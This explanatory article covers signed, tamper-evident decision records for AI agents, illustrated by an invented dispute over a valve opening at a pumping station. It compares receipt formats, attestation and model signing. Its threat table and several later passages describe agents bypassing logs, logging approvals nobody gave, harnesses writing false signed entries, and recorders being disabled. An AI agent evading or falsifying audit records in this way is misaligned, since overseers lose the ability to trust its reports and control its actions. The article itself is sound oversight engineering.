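# Cryptographic attestation of AI decisions at the point of action

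## What is a signed decision record, and what dispute is it meant to settle?

A signed decision record is an entry that software writes and digitally signs when an AI system decides something or acts, so that an outsider can check later whether anyone has altered it. The entry gives the decision, the model that made it, the policy (the exact set of rules) in force, and the state of the system at that moment. Engineers propose such records for AI systems that act without a person watching, from software agents that send email to controllers attached to physical equipment. Some specifications call these records "receipts". One of them, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), requires every receipt to have a signature that a checker can verify offline.

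In an invented example, a water pumping station loses its network link on 1 June at 16:23:30 and regains it on 4 June at 16:23:30. For those three days, a model on a local computer runs the station alone. It makes a decision every 30 seconds, and software on the same computer writes a record of each one, 8,640 in all. According to record 4,182, dated 3 June at 03:14:00, the model opened valve V-12 under policy W-3, version 5.

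Weeks later, three parties disagree about why valve V-12 opened. The company that owns and runs the station blames the model. The model's supplier suspects that someone at the station loaded a different model, or that the right model received a bad sensor reading. A regulator wants to know whether the rules allowed the valve to open, and whether it also opened at times nobody has mentioned. Together, they are asking which model made the decision, which rules applied, what readings the model had and what condition the computer was in, whether the event happened at 03:14, and whether anyone has left anything out.

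The station would keep an ordinary log anyway, as a text file or database table on the owner's computer. This log is useful for finding faults, but it is poor evidence in this dispute because an administrator at the company can change "V-12" to "V-11" or delete the line, and the altered file will look exactly like an unaltered one. Even if the owner changed nothing, it can't prove that, and the other two have no reason to believe it.

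A filed copy of policy W-3 does not help much either, because it shows which rules the company adopted, while the dispute is about which rules the computer applied. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) quotes a statement by OPAQUE, which sells secure-computing technology, that written policies and configurations do not by themselves prove which controls stayed in force while a system ran. The point is sound, though OPAQUE has a commercial interest in making it.

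### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash or digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, always returns 256 bits. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs that share a digest. If someone changes V-12 to V-11 in record 4,182, the digest changes, and anyone who kept the old digest can see that the record has changed.

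A hash alone would not stop a dishonest owner. Anyone can compute one, so whoever edits the record can also compute a fresh digest and file it beside the new text. A digital signature closes that gap with a key pair, two mathematically linked values. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anybody who wants it. Signing and checking record 4,182 then goes like this:

1. Software at the station computes the digest, h = H(record).
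2. It combines the digest with the private key to make the signature, s = Sign(private key, h), and stores s with the record.
3. Weeks later the verifier, meaning whoever checks the record, computes the digest again from the copy in hand.
4. The verifier runs Verify(public key, h, s), which returns "valid" or "invalid".

The result is "valid" only if the record is unchanged since the station signed it and the public key matches the private key used to sign it. (EdDSA, one of the three methods NIST approves, takes the whole message as input instead of a digest, but the check works to the same effect.) The public key can check signatures but can't create them, so the station can safely give it to the supplier and the regulator. Anyone with a copy of the record can still read it, as NIST's glossary entry for *digital signature* expressly excludes confidentiality from the protection a signature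 gives.

The check cannot show whose key signed the record. The NIST standard gives the example of an impostor who generates a valid key pair, signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States. The signature still passes the check. A certificate is a small file that contains a public key and the identity of its owner, signed by a certification authority, a body that both sides trust. With a certificate for the station's key, the regulator can link the key that signed record 4,182 to the control computer at this pumping station.

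All of this depends on the private key staying secret. NIST cautions that when another party generates the key pair, the owner has to trust that party not to sign in the owner's name. If the supplier created the station's key at the factory and kept a copy, either of two parties on opposite sides of the dispute could have produced a valid signature on record 4,182.

### Two meanings of "attestation"

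The word "attestation" has two meanings in this field, and confusing them makes a record look stronger than it is.

In software supply chains, an attestation is a signed statement about a piece of software. SLSA's *Software attestations* defines the term this way and warns against confusing it with the other meaning. SLSA is a set of guidelines for protecting software on its way from source code to user. A company might sign a statement that it built a certain program with a certain command. SLSA specifies that the signature denotes only who created the statement, so it doesn't show whether the company really built the program that way.

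In the other, narrower meaning, a device produces signed evidence about itself, chiefly about the software it has loaded, so that someone at a distance can decide whether to trust it. A protected chip or a special processor feature typically does the signing, and "hardware attestation" is the clearer name. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the sequence: the device sends its evidence, a checking service compares it with expected values, and a "relying party" acts on the result. In one of the paper's use cases, which is close to the pumping station, equipment that controls a dangerous physical process accepts commands only from a device that has passed such a check and is acting within policy. At the station, the valve's controller would be the relying party and the local computer would be the device being checked.

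A decision record is an attestation in the broad sense of a signed statement. Hardware attestation can support only the part of that statement about what software the machine had loaded. For example, a measurement from the computer's last start-up contains no information about a valve that opened on 3 June.

### Who writes the record, and who could falsify it

The model only takes in readings and returns a decision. The harness is the software that passes the readings to the model, carries out the decision by sending a command to the valve, and normally logs what happened. Together, the model and harness make up the agent. The operator is the organisation that runs the system, here the station's owner, and it usually holds both the log and the signing key. The verifier checks the record later and was not present when the decision was made.

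That leaves the harness as the only source of evidence in most systems today. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Whether a signature helps depends on who is falsifying the record.

| Who | What they could falsify at the station | Effect of the signature |
|---|---|---|
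| An outsider who breaks in over the network | Edit or delete stored records | Edits show, as long as the private key is secret. A deletion leaves a gap in the numbering and no bad signature |
| The agent | Move the valve by a path that bypasses the log, or log an approval that nobody gave | None. The harness signs whatever it writes |
| The operator | Edit a record and sign it again, or run another model under the old name | None, if the operator has the private key and nobody else has an earlier copy |
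| Someone holding the device | Extract the key, set the clock back, or feed false readings into the sensor wires | None. The false record carries a valid signature |

A signature protects a record against people who lack the signing key, but the person with the strongest motive to change the record often has that key. The owner, the supplier and the regulator suspect one another rather than outsiders, and the people they suspect had access to the machine, the key or the model. Signing takes little computation and is well understood, but most of the difficulty in the subject comes from this mismatch between the people a signature guards against and the people under suspicion.

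### Four claims

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists six claims that operators commonly make. One of them is "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." A sentence like that runs together several claims that need separate evidence. Applied to the station's records, they are:

- the record is unchanged since the station signed it;
- a given key signed it;
- what it says is true;
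- nothing is missing.

A valid signature is good evidence that the record is unchanged and that a given key signed it, but it is no evidence that the record is true. Dai and colleagues put a hash-based seal on a harness's records and made the harness write false entries as it ran, and the seal still verified. Record 4,182 could likewise have a valid signature even if the computer's memory held a different model file from the one recorded.

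Zhao takes the distinction between truth and completeness from financial auditing. ISA 315, an international auditing standard, separates "occurrence", that the recorded events happened, from "completeness", that the records include every event. To test occurrence, an auditor at the station would start from record 4,182 and look for other evidence that the valve opened, such as a jump on a flow meter at 03:14. To test completeness, the auditor would start from the flow meter and look for a record to match each jump, so the log alone would not be enough.

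Because the station makes one decision every 30 seconds, three days should produce 8,640 records, and a count would show if any were missing. But the count would not reveal an unrecorded command that reached the valve between two scheduled decisions. Zhao constructs a similar case in which a firm's email agent keeps a signed log. Every entry verifies, and the log lists three external emails with attachments. The mail gateway, a separate system that all external email passes through, shows four. Its records don't establish who sent the fourth, since a person might have used the same account, but the signed log alone would not have shown that the email existed.

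Some proposals for signed records do not address completeness, meaning whether every action has a record. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes "governance receipts" to address the limits of ordinary audit logs and lists five properties they provide: integrity, non-repudiation (the signer cannot easily deny having signed), policy provenance, replay verifiability and decision transparency. All five apply only to receipts that exist, so an action that never produced a receipt violates none of them.

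The signature alone answers none of the five questions about V-12. Four of them (which model, which rules, what readings and what time) are about truth, and the fifth is about completeness. The signature does commit the owner to one version of the record. If the owner gave the regulator a signed copy of record 4,182 on 4 June, it cannot credibly produce a different version in July. The parties can then argue about whether the log was right rather than what it contained, which is useful, but less than the word "proof" suggests.

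The parties also need to state their dispute in a form that records can settle. Zhao would have them agree on four things before reaching any verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "The station ran safely" is unusable because it specifies none of these. "Every opening of V-12 between 1 June at 16:23:30 and 4 June at 16:23:30 complied with W-3, version 5" is usable once the parties agree on the records and the rule. One authenticated opening that violated the policy contradicts this claim, while supporting it requires evidence about every opening in the period. If a necessary record is missing, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable". These verdicts do not determine who is legally liable.

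### Why interest grew in 2026

The cryptography is decades old, but AI agents now have permission to act. NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* describes agents that work with limited human supervision and could greatly increase the scale and range of what software does by itself. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) described a possible NIST project on identifying and authorising such agents and asked for comments. Among other questions, it asked how organisations can ensure that agents log "actions and intent" in tamper-proof, verifiable ways, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*. It drew around 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026).

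The EU's AI Act will also require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took on TRACE, a specification for hardware-backed records of what AI agents do. OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and linked the need for it to a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

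The Linux Foundation's *Linux Foundation Welcomes TRACE to Advance Verifiable Runtime Evidence for AI Workloads* (2026) quotes an OPAQUE executive who argues that runtime evidence works as a standard only if it is "not controlled by the vendor producing it". Moving the specification to a nonprofit meets that condition for the format, but does not give the pumping station's log a neutral keeper. There is also no agreement yet on what such a log should contain. Biometric Update's report from an industry conference describes many ideas for delivering evidence about agents, but says work on what evidence to require and when is unfinished.

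## What does a decision record contain, and when is it written?

A decision record is a short text made of named fields, usually in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. Record 4,182 from the invented pumping station needs about a dozen fields to help with the dispute over valve V-12. The signature protects every field equally, but the values are not all equally reliable, because the harness worked out some itself and copied others from a clock, a settings file or another machine's reply.

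| Field | Content in record 4,182 | Who knows it first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 4,182 | The harness, which counts its own entries |
| Time | 3 June, 03:14:00 | Nobody at the station. The harness copies the computer's clock |
| Device | The station's control computer | Whoever installed it. The harness copies the name from a settings file |
| Model | Name and weights digest (a hash of the model's file) | The program that loads the file. Many harnesses copy only a name |
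| Policy | W-3, version 5, and a hash of the rules | The component that applies the rules |
| Input hash | Hash of the sensor readings | The harness knows what arrived, but only the sensor touches the water |
| State hash | Hash of the loaded software and settings | The computer, reporting on itself, unless a separate chip measures it |
| Action and arguments | Open V-12 | The harness, which sends the command |
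| Policy result | Allowed | The component that applies the rules |
| Outcome | Opened | A position sensor on the valve. The harness copies the valve controller's reply |
| Previous hash | Hash of record 4,181 | The harness, which computes it |
| Signature | A value computed over the fields above | The holder of the private key |

A verifier can test the first two fields against each other. The first record was written on 1 June at 16:23:30, and record 4,182 comes 4,181 intervals of 30 seconds later, so its time should be 3 June at 03:14:00, as it is. A mismatch would reveal that the clock had jumped, but a match is weaker evidence because the same harness wrote both values. In *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, Sahu (2026) labels the time "host-asserted" and advises verifiers not to rely on it where an adversary controls the machine.

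The outcome field is probably the easiest to read too much into. Suppose the valve is jammed, and its controller returns "done" as soon as it receives a command. Even a harness that works correctly will then record an opening that never happened. In June, the format proposed in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) offered records of what an agent "did". By August, Toraman had changed the wording to what the agent "was recorded as doing at the governed boundary", which is a smaller and more accurate claim.

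A copied value becomes better evidence if its original source signs it too. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) includes an optional field for this. At the station, a pressure sensor with its own key could sign a claim about the 03:14 reading, which the harness would put inside record 4,182. Under Farley's conditions, the regulator must get the sensor's key from somewhere other than the record and have grounds to believe that the record's signer does not control that key. Otherwise, the owner could vouch for itself under a second name. Even a genuine sensor signature is not tied to one decision. The harness could attach the same signed reading to fifty records, so the regulator must also check that the reading's time fits the decision.

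xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, takes a simpler route, in which the party that calls a tool can add its own signature to the record of the call. If the valve controller issued the record and the harness co-signed it, neither could later present a different version alone.

### Hashes in place of contents

Several fields in record 4,182 hold a hash of some data instead of the data itself. This keeps the record small and keeps private material out of a file that may go to auditors and courts. However, somebody has to keep the original data, which is easy to forget. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) explains that a hash lets a verifier who already has a candidate input test whether it matches. If the station overwrites its sensor history after a week, nobody will still have the data needed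 to check the input hash in record 4,182.

Farley goes further and forbids raw tool arguments in the record. In Farley's format, record 4,182 could name a tool such as "open_valve", but it would contain only a hash of the arguments, not the text "V-12". This would make a dispute about which valve opened harder to settle unless the owner had kept the arguments elsewhere.

A hash can also fail to hide its input if the input is easy to guess, as Chueayen warns. If a pumping station had four sensors with coarse readings, for example, an outsider could hash every plausible combination until one matched the record.

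Farley's optional "commitment mode" counters the guessing with a salt, a random value of at least 16 bytes that the harness adds to each field before hashing. The mode also lets the owner reveal one field and withhold the rest. The harness hashes each field with its name and salt, and then hashes the results together in pairs until a single value, the root, remains:

- leaf = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ {name, salt, value})
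- parent = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

Here ‖ means "followed by", and the signature covers the root. To reveal only the policy field, the owner gives the regulator that field's name, value and salt, plus the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root (three for a record with eight fields). The regulator recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one.

### Fixing the bytes

A signature protects an exact sequence of bytes, and JSON allows many sequences for the same data. Here are two ways to write part of record 4,182, with an added field for how far the valve should open:

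```
{"valve":"V-12","action":"open","percent":100.0}
{"action": "open", "percent": 100, "valve": "V-12"}
```

Most programs would treat the two as equivalent, but the first is 48 bytes long and the second 51, and they have different hashes. If the harness signs the first and the regulator's software saves the record in the second form, the signature check will fail even though nobody has changed anything. False alarms like this give a dishonest owner an innocent explanation for a real failure.

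The remedy is canonicalisation, a set of rules that turns every equivalent text into the same bytes. Sorting the field names, removing the spaces and writing whole numbers without a decimal point turns both texts into this one, of 46 bytes:

```
{"action":"open","percent":100,"valve":"V-12"}
```

Farley uses the published JSON Canonicalization Scheme for this. Chueayen's rules are similar but handle numbers differently. Sahu fixes the order of the outer fields by hand and sorts only the names inside the action's parameters. Software written for one of these formats will therefore reject valid records in another.

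JSON does not reliably prevent a field name from appearing twice, and programs differ in which value they keep. If a record contains both "valve":"V-11" and "valve":"V-12", the signer could see one valve and the regulator the other, so Chueayen requires verifiers to reject it. Programs also differ in how they print decimals, so Sahu suggests using whole numbers in a stated unit. At the station, pressure could be recorded in millibars.

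With the bytes fixed, the harness makes the record like this:

1. It collects the field values, including the hash of record 4,181.
2. It converts them to canonical bytes.
3. It signs those bytes with the private key.
4. It attaches the signature and stores the record.
5. It hashes the finished record and keeps the result for record 4,183.

For step 3, Farley, Sahu and Chueayen all use Ed25519, a form of EdDSA, which takes the whole message as input. Programmers may mistakenly hash the bytes first, as with some other methods, but a correct verifier will reject the resulting signatures. Farley explicitly forbids hashing first.

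In step 4, the harness may treat a record as stored before it is safe on permanent storage. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* describes the logging part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, software that checks AI agents' actions against rules. It separates "write", which accepts an entry, from "flush", after which earlier entries should be safe on permanent storage. A power cut between the two could erase the record.

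A verifier also needs to know which fields the signature or hash leaves out. Sahu's format has no model field. It allows extra fields, but the signature doesn't cover them. If the station added a top-level "model" field, someone could change it without invalidating the signature on record 4,182, although the hash in record 4,183 would no longer match. The station would do better to put the model's name among the action's parameters, which the signature covers. Chueayen avoids the problem by making verifiers reject any record with an unknown field.

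The gap in Microsoft's draft is more serious for this dispute. The hash of each entry in its main audit chain covers nine fields, but not the policy version, the approver's identity or the hash of the action's arguments. Microsoft warns that someone could alter these without changing the entry's hash, and plans to cover them in version 1.1. Until then, an administrator could change "version 5" to "version 4" and the entry would still pass its check.

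### Before the action, after it, or both

The harness can record the intended action before it sends the command to V-12, or record the outcome afterwards. It can also write both records, perhaps numbering them 4,182a and 4,182b so that the three days still produce 8,640 numbers. The choice matters mainly when the computer loses power between these steps.

| When the power fails | Intent record only | Outcome record only | Both |
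|---|---|---|---|
| After the moment for the intent record, before the command | A record of an opening that never happened | No opening and no record | An intent with no outcome |
| After the valve opens, before the moment for the outcome record | A record of an opening that did happen | An opening with no record | An intent with no outcome |

An intent record looks the same whether or not the valve moved. An outcome record alone is worse for the regulator, because the crash may remove all trace of the disputed event. If the system writes both, a verifier who finds intent record 4,182a without outcome record 4,182b still can't tell whether the valve opened, but knows to check the flow meter for 03:14.

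When the harness restarts and finds a decision record with no outcome record, it could read the valve's position and add an outcome record marked as late. It also has to determine whether to resend the command, since repeating "open V-12" is harmless but repeating "open V-12 a further 10%" may not be. The second record adds little overhead at this pace, with two signatures every 30 seconds instead of one.

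The published formats record different moments, though their names don't make this obvious. Farley's basic record gives the result of the policy check, so "allow" means that the rules permitted the action, not that it took place. Farley also allows records after execution, which can include how long the tool ran. Sahu requires a field for whether the action succeeded, so the harness has to wait for the result.

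Chueayen's "outcome" describes an earlier step, since "ALLOWED" means that a request could go to the model. The format has no field for the model's answer. At the station, it would support a claim that the issuer let certain sensor readings through to the model at 03:14, but no claim about V-12. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) starts even earlier, with a permission that the user signs before the agent's software takes control.

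*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) comes closest to the pair. Its format has one entry for a tool call and another for the result, linked by an identifier. But it requires software that builds the record gradually to sign only when the conversation ends or at defined checkpoints, and it notes that a signature can't reveal changes made before signing. If the station treated the whole outage as one conversation and signed on reconnection, record 4,182 would stay unsigned for a little over 37 hours. Frequent checkpoints would shorten that time.

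### If the record cannot be written

An intent record is dependable only if the harness waits for it. *Tamper-Proof Artificial Intelligence (AI) Decision Chains* (Kulkarni, D K and Priya R) describes a design called the Cryptographic Agent Provenance Ledger, which withholds each model output until it has created a record and assigned the record a place in the sequence. Secure hardware certifies the records later, in batches, so the valve would not have to wait for that step.

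Speed is a minor concern at a pumping station that makes a decision every 30 seconds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports policy decisions that took less than ten microseconds each, though this was measured on the core of the policy engine, not a complete system with a disk. Farley recommends keeping a policy check under 5 milliseconds, which is one six-thousandth of the time between decisions.

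A recorder that stops working is a harder problem. Tallam's architecture is "fail-closed", meaning an action does not go ahead unless every control that applies to it has confirmed its part. If writing the record were one of those controls, V-12 would stay shut if the disk filled up at 02:00.

Microsoft makes the opposite choice in its toolkit, where logging must not block decisions and a failed write must not raise an error in the calling program. The event exporter queues up to 1,024 events by default. When the queue is full, the exporter discards the oldest event and counts it as dropped.

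At the station, one event every 30 seconds would fill the queue in about eight and a half hours. If exports failed for the whole outage and the events waited in the queue, only the last 1,024 of 8,640 would remain at reconnection, and number 4,182 would be lost. The regulator could learn from the count of discarded events how many were missing, but not what they contained.

Microsoft's choice makes sense for a busy online service, since few companies would want a full log disk to take it down. It is harder to defend when the log is meant to be evidence. If logging never blocks an action, someone who wants to open V-12 without a record could break the recorder first, and the valve would still open. A fail-closed rule prevents this, but it also lets anyone who can fill the disk stop the station.

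Neither rule suits every action. If opening V-12 relieves dangerous pressure, the valve should open even if the disk has failed and the action goes unrecorded. If opening it releases untreated water, the harness should wait until it can write the record. A sensible owner would decide this for each action before an outage, write the exceptions into policy W-3 and reserve some storage for emergency entries. This approach is weaker when the same valve can need different rules on different nights, because the exception then has to depend on the pressure reading, which the harness only copied and did not measure.

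Microsoft's toolkit also has a separate component that signs records. In the component's tutorial, *Offline-Verifiable Decision Receipts*, a small program produces a signed record of each tool call, and a second program checks the records without a network. One of the calls is to delete a file, which the policy forbids. The second program verifies the record of this call just as it verifies the records of permitted calls. Because the signing component is separate, knowing that a station uses Microsoft's toolkit is not enough to tell whether it keeps signed records or a log that may discard entries.

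### The 2026 formats compared

*TRACE* (2026), the specification the Linux Foundation took on in August, differs most from the others because it starts from the hardware. Its sample record, for a payments agent, contains the model's name and weights digest, a measurement of the software on the machine, a hash of the policy, a hash of the transcript of the agent's tool calls, and the number of calls, which is three. One record can therefore cover several actions. To find V-12 in such a record, the regulator would need the transcript as well as its hash.

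The sample also shows that a valid signature does not prove a record's time field is correct. Its issue time, a count of seconds since 1970, converts to 23 June 2025, while the address of its registry entry gives 23 June 2026. This is presumably a documentation error, but a signature over the record would still verify.

| Format and version | Signer | Main fields | Special hardware | Offline checking |
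|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TRACE*, v0.1, developer preview, June 2026 | A key rooted in the hardware's attestation | Model and weights digest, machine measurement, policy hash, hash of tool calls | Required: Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP or Nvidia H100, with one further option by arrangement | Yes, without contacting the issuer |
| Farley, version 03, 29 August 2026 | The issuer, typically software between the agent and its tools | Tool, decision, time. Optional: policy digest, previous hash, outside evidence | None | Yes, with the issuer's public key |
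| Sahu, version 00, 16 August 2026 | The software beside the agent that enforces the rules | Action, parameters, success, time, previous hash | None | Yes, with a key obtained separately |
| Chueayen, version 02, 8 August 2026 | The issuer, which decides whether a request reaches the model | Request hash, model name, policy names, outcome, time | None | Yes, with a key obtained separately |
| Birkholz and colleagues, version 01, 31 August 2026 | Not fixed. The format names the recording tool separately from the agent | Messages, tool calls and results, reasoning, model name | None | Yes, with the full record and the signer's key |

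"Offline" in the last column describes the verifier. A station without a network can sign records in any of the last four formats, because signing requires only the harness's key. It may not be able to produce a TRACE record. The TRACE sample includes an assessment from a checking service and an entry in a public registry, and if those services run elsewhere, the station could obtain neither until 4 June. The chips on the list are also found mostly in servers, and a small industrial computer may have none of them.

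The formats differ most in the hardware column. Of the five, only TRACE has a dedicated field for the weights digest, which bears most directly on the supplier's suspicion that someone swapped the model. Chueayen records a model's name, as do Birkholz and colleagues, while Farley and Sahu have no standard field for the model in a record of an action. Chueayen states that the format does not establish that the named model ran, and leaves that to attestation by the machine. *AIR v1* (2026) addresses this with receipts for single model outputs, but only for programs inside a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine.

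Of the five formats, Sahu's probably fits the station as described best. It runs on ordinary equipment, requires a link to the previous record, and can include the valve, the policy and the model's name among its signed parameters. The owner would still have to decide what to include, and two owners could choose differently while both following the format.

None of the five is an established standard. TRACE may still change before version 1.0. The other four are Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it, and the IETF's standard notice says drafts should be cited only as "work in progress". The IETF's website listed an earlier version of Farley's draft as an individual submission that was not in any publication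 process. Slides for *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, presented at an IETF meeting, give the lack of a standard as the reason for the work. The field is also crowded, and Sahu alone cites seven other drafts for signed or chained records of what agents do.

Anyone who reads these records years later will need the version number, because software that followed earlier versions of Farley's draft shortened the policy digest to 16 characters and built it differently. Farley now advises verifiers to treat those older values as labels they cannot recompute. If the station had used that software, record 4,182 would still have a valid signature, but the regulator could not use its policy field to confirm that the rules in force were W-3, version 5.

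## How can a record show which model made the decision?

The model field in record 4,182 could contain anything from a product name to a hash of all the model's parameters. The choice matters most to the supplier, who suspects that someone at the invented pumping station loaded a different model.

A model's name is the weakest evidence of which model made a decision. Suppose a record lists the model as "pump-control 2.1". The harness copied that name from a settings file, so new records will still show it if the owner swaps the model without changing the settings. The supplier can also reuse the name for a different model, such as a corrected version. Records from before and after the correction would then look alike, and a regulator who asked for "pump-control 2.1" in July might receive a different model from the one the station used in June.

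Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, tested a similar trick on a cloud server that ran a language model. They altered the serving program but left the name it reported unchanged, so the name did not reveal the alteration. However, a hash-based measurement of the software loaded at start-up no longer matched the approved one, so neither the customer nor the model's owner released any secrets to the server.

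Signing the record does not prove which model made the decision, because the agent itself fills in the field that identifies the model. Farley notes of another self-reported field that signatures "do not vouch for its semantic accuracy".

### The weights digest

A model's learned parameters, or weights, are numbers stored in one or more files. A weights digest is a hash of those files, and hashing the same files again gives the same digest. The supplier could therefore hash its archived copy of the model and compare the result with the digest in record 4,182.

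A file of many gigabytes does not have to fit in memory, because the hash function works through it in pieces. SHA-256 takes 64 bytes at a time and carries a 32-byte running state from each block to the next:

- state₀ = a fixed starting value
- stateᵢ = f(stateᵢ₋₁, blockᵢ)
- digest = the state after the last block

If the station's model filled 4 GB, the computer would process about 62.5 million blocks. Processing each block requires the result from the previous one, so several processors cannot share the work on a single file. But suppliers often split large models across several files. A program can hash those files in parallel, list their names and hashes in a manifest, and hash the manifest to get one digest for the whole model.

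The time needed to hash a model file is its size divided by the hashing speed, which varies greatly between devices. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, timed a related step on a microcontroller, in which the chip checks a model against a stored hash and decrypts part of it. The step took 19.32 milliseconds with 5 KB of encrypted model and 76.57 milliseconds with 39.5 KB, or about 1.66 milliseconds for each extra kilobyte. At that rate, a 4 GB model, which is too large for such a chip to hold, would take almost two hours. This overestimates the hashing time because it includes decryption.

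The server used by Li and colleagues is a better guide for a computer that could hold a 4 GB model. It took a median of 6.2 seconds, including hashing, to load a model of about 0.3 GB (0.6 billion parameters, most of them at four bits each). It therefore hashed at roughly 50 MB a second or faster. At 50 MB a second, hashing 4 GB takes 80 seconds, so a station computer that slow could not hash the whole model before each decision if decisions were 30 seconds apart. It would have to hash the model once, at start-up, and copy the digest into every record.

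### What the weights digest leaves out

The same weights can behave differently under different settings. Li and colleagues' server combined a general language model with an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that fits a model to one task. In this case the task was to extract hotel and restaurant requirements from conversations. Each adapted part of the model computes:

output = W₀h + λB(Ah)

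Here h is the input to that part, W₀ contains the general model's weights, A and B come from the adapter, and λ is a setting that scales the adapter's contribution. The researchers ran 48 requests three times with λ at 2 and again with λ at 0. The two outputs differed in all 144 pairs. With λ at 0, the outputs were identical to those of the general model alone, even though the software had loaded the adapter intact.

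A record with correct digests for both files would have looked the same in both runs. If the model's knowledge of the station's valves came from an adapter, a technician could switch that knowledge off with one setting, and record 4,182 would still contain the digests the supplier expected.

Several other things can change in the same way:

| What else shapes the decision | A change at the station that the weights digest would miss |
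|---|---|
| Adapter | A technician loads an adapter meant for another site |
| Numerical precision | The software rounds the weights to four bits as it loads them |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads | A new version splits "V-12" differently |
| System prompt, the model's standing instructions | Someone deletes a line about keeping V-12 shut at night |
| Tool definitions | The number sent to "open_valve" changes from per cent open to degrees of turn |
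| Sampling settings | A higher "temperature" makes the model pick unlikely answers more often |
| Inference software, which runs the model | An update adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding |
| Documents the model can look up | Someone adds a false maintenance note |

Li and colleagues also ran the same adapter on two kinds of hardware, with the general model at 16-bit precision on a graphics processor and at 4-bit precision on an ordinary processor. The share of fully correct answers fell only from 62% to 60%, but the two versions produced the same text for just 310 of 400 inputs. Precision, software and hardware all differed, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Similar overall accuracy doesn't settle a dispute about a single valve, because V-12 could be among the 90 cases that changed.

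One response is to make the identifier cover more than the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a model identifier that commits the provider to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule together. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) keeps the weights digest separate and uses a signed statement to link it to the system prompt, input and output. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) adds tool descriptions, agent definitions and the indexes that models search to the list of things to verify.

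Separate digests for the weights, system prompt and settings would probably serve the station better than a single digest covering them all. With a single digest, the regulator could not tell a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt from a new model, since either would change the whole value. Separate digests could show the parties that the weights matched the supplier's copy but the prompt did not. The owner would have to keep the prompt and settings files as well.

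### What a model signature vouches for

A digest is useful to the regulator only if it can be tied to the supplier's model, which model signing makes possible. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The supplier's software hashes every file in the model, including the configuration and tokenizer, and writes a manifest. Each entry gives a file's path and hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The supplier then signs the manifest and publishes the signature as a separate file. To check a copy, the station hashes its own files, compares the hashes with those in the manifest and verifies the signature.

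The format accepts several kinds of key, from company certificates to bare keys with no identity attached. It also works with Sigstore, a service that lets people sign with an online account instead of a private key they must guard for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced a version of the tool in which the person checking a model states which account should have signed it and which company vouches for that account. The station therefore has to know in advance which account belongs to its supplier.

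NVIDIA has used the format to sign all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One of them, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, is 131.43 GB and would take about 44 minutes to hash at 50 MB a second.

NVIDIA's further claim that signing lets compliance teams "prove the integrity of every model in use" goes too far. The supplier signs a model before delivery, so the signature on the station's model already existed when V-12 opened and would be just as valid if the model had never run. If the station kept both the current model and an older one with a known fault, both signatures would verify, and neither would show which model ran at 03:14.

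A signed manifest can still settle whether the supplier released the model. If the digest in record 4,182 matches the manifest, the supplier cannot plausibly deny it. The evidence that the harness used that model is weaker, because it rests on the harness's own report.

### From the file to the memory

A program that checks a model usually reads the file, hashes it, and then tells the inference software where to find it. The inference software opens the file again, so anyone who can replace the file between the two reads can run a different model even though the digest was correct.

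Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the general model's weights just after the check. All 180 outputs changed when the inference software reopened the file, but none changed when the program passed on the bytes it had already checked. When they replaced the file before the check, all 24 attempts failed because the hash no longer matched.

Passing on the checked bytes adds little loading time. The median was 6.2 seconds, against 5.6 for reopening the file, and runs varied enough that the true difference could be zero. Read-only storage also prevented changes to the file between checking and loading, as long as nobody could bypass it. Li and colleagues' loader also will not start if the set of files differs from the approved list, which would stop someone from adding an extra adapter alongside the signed files.

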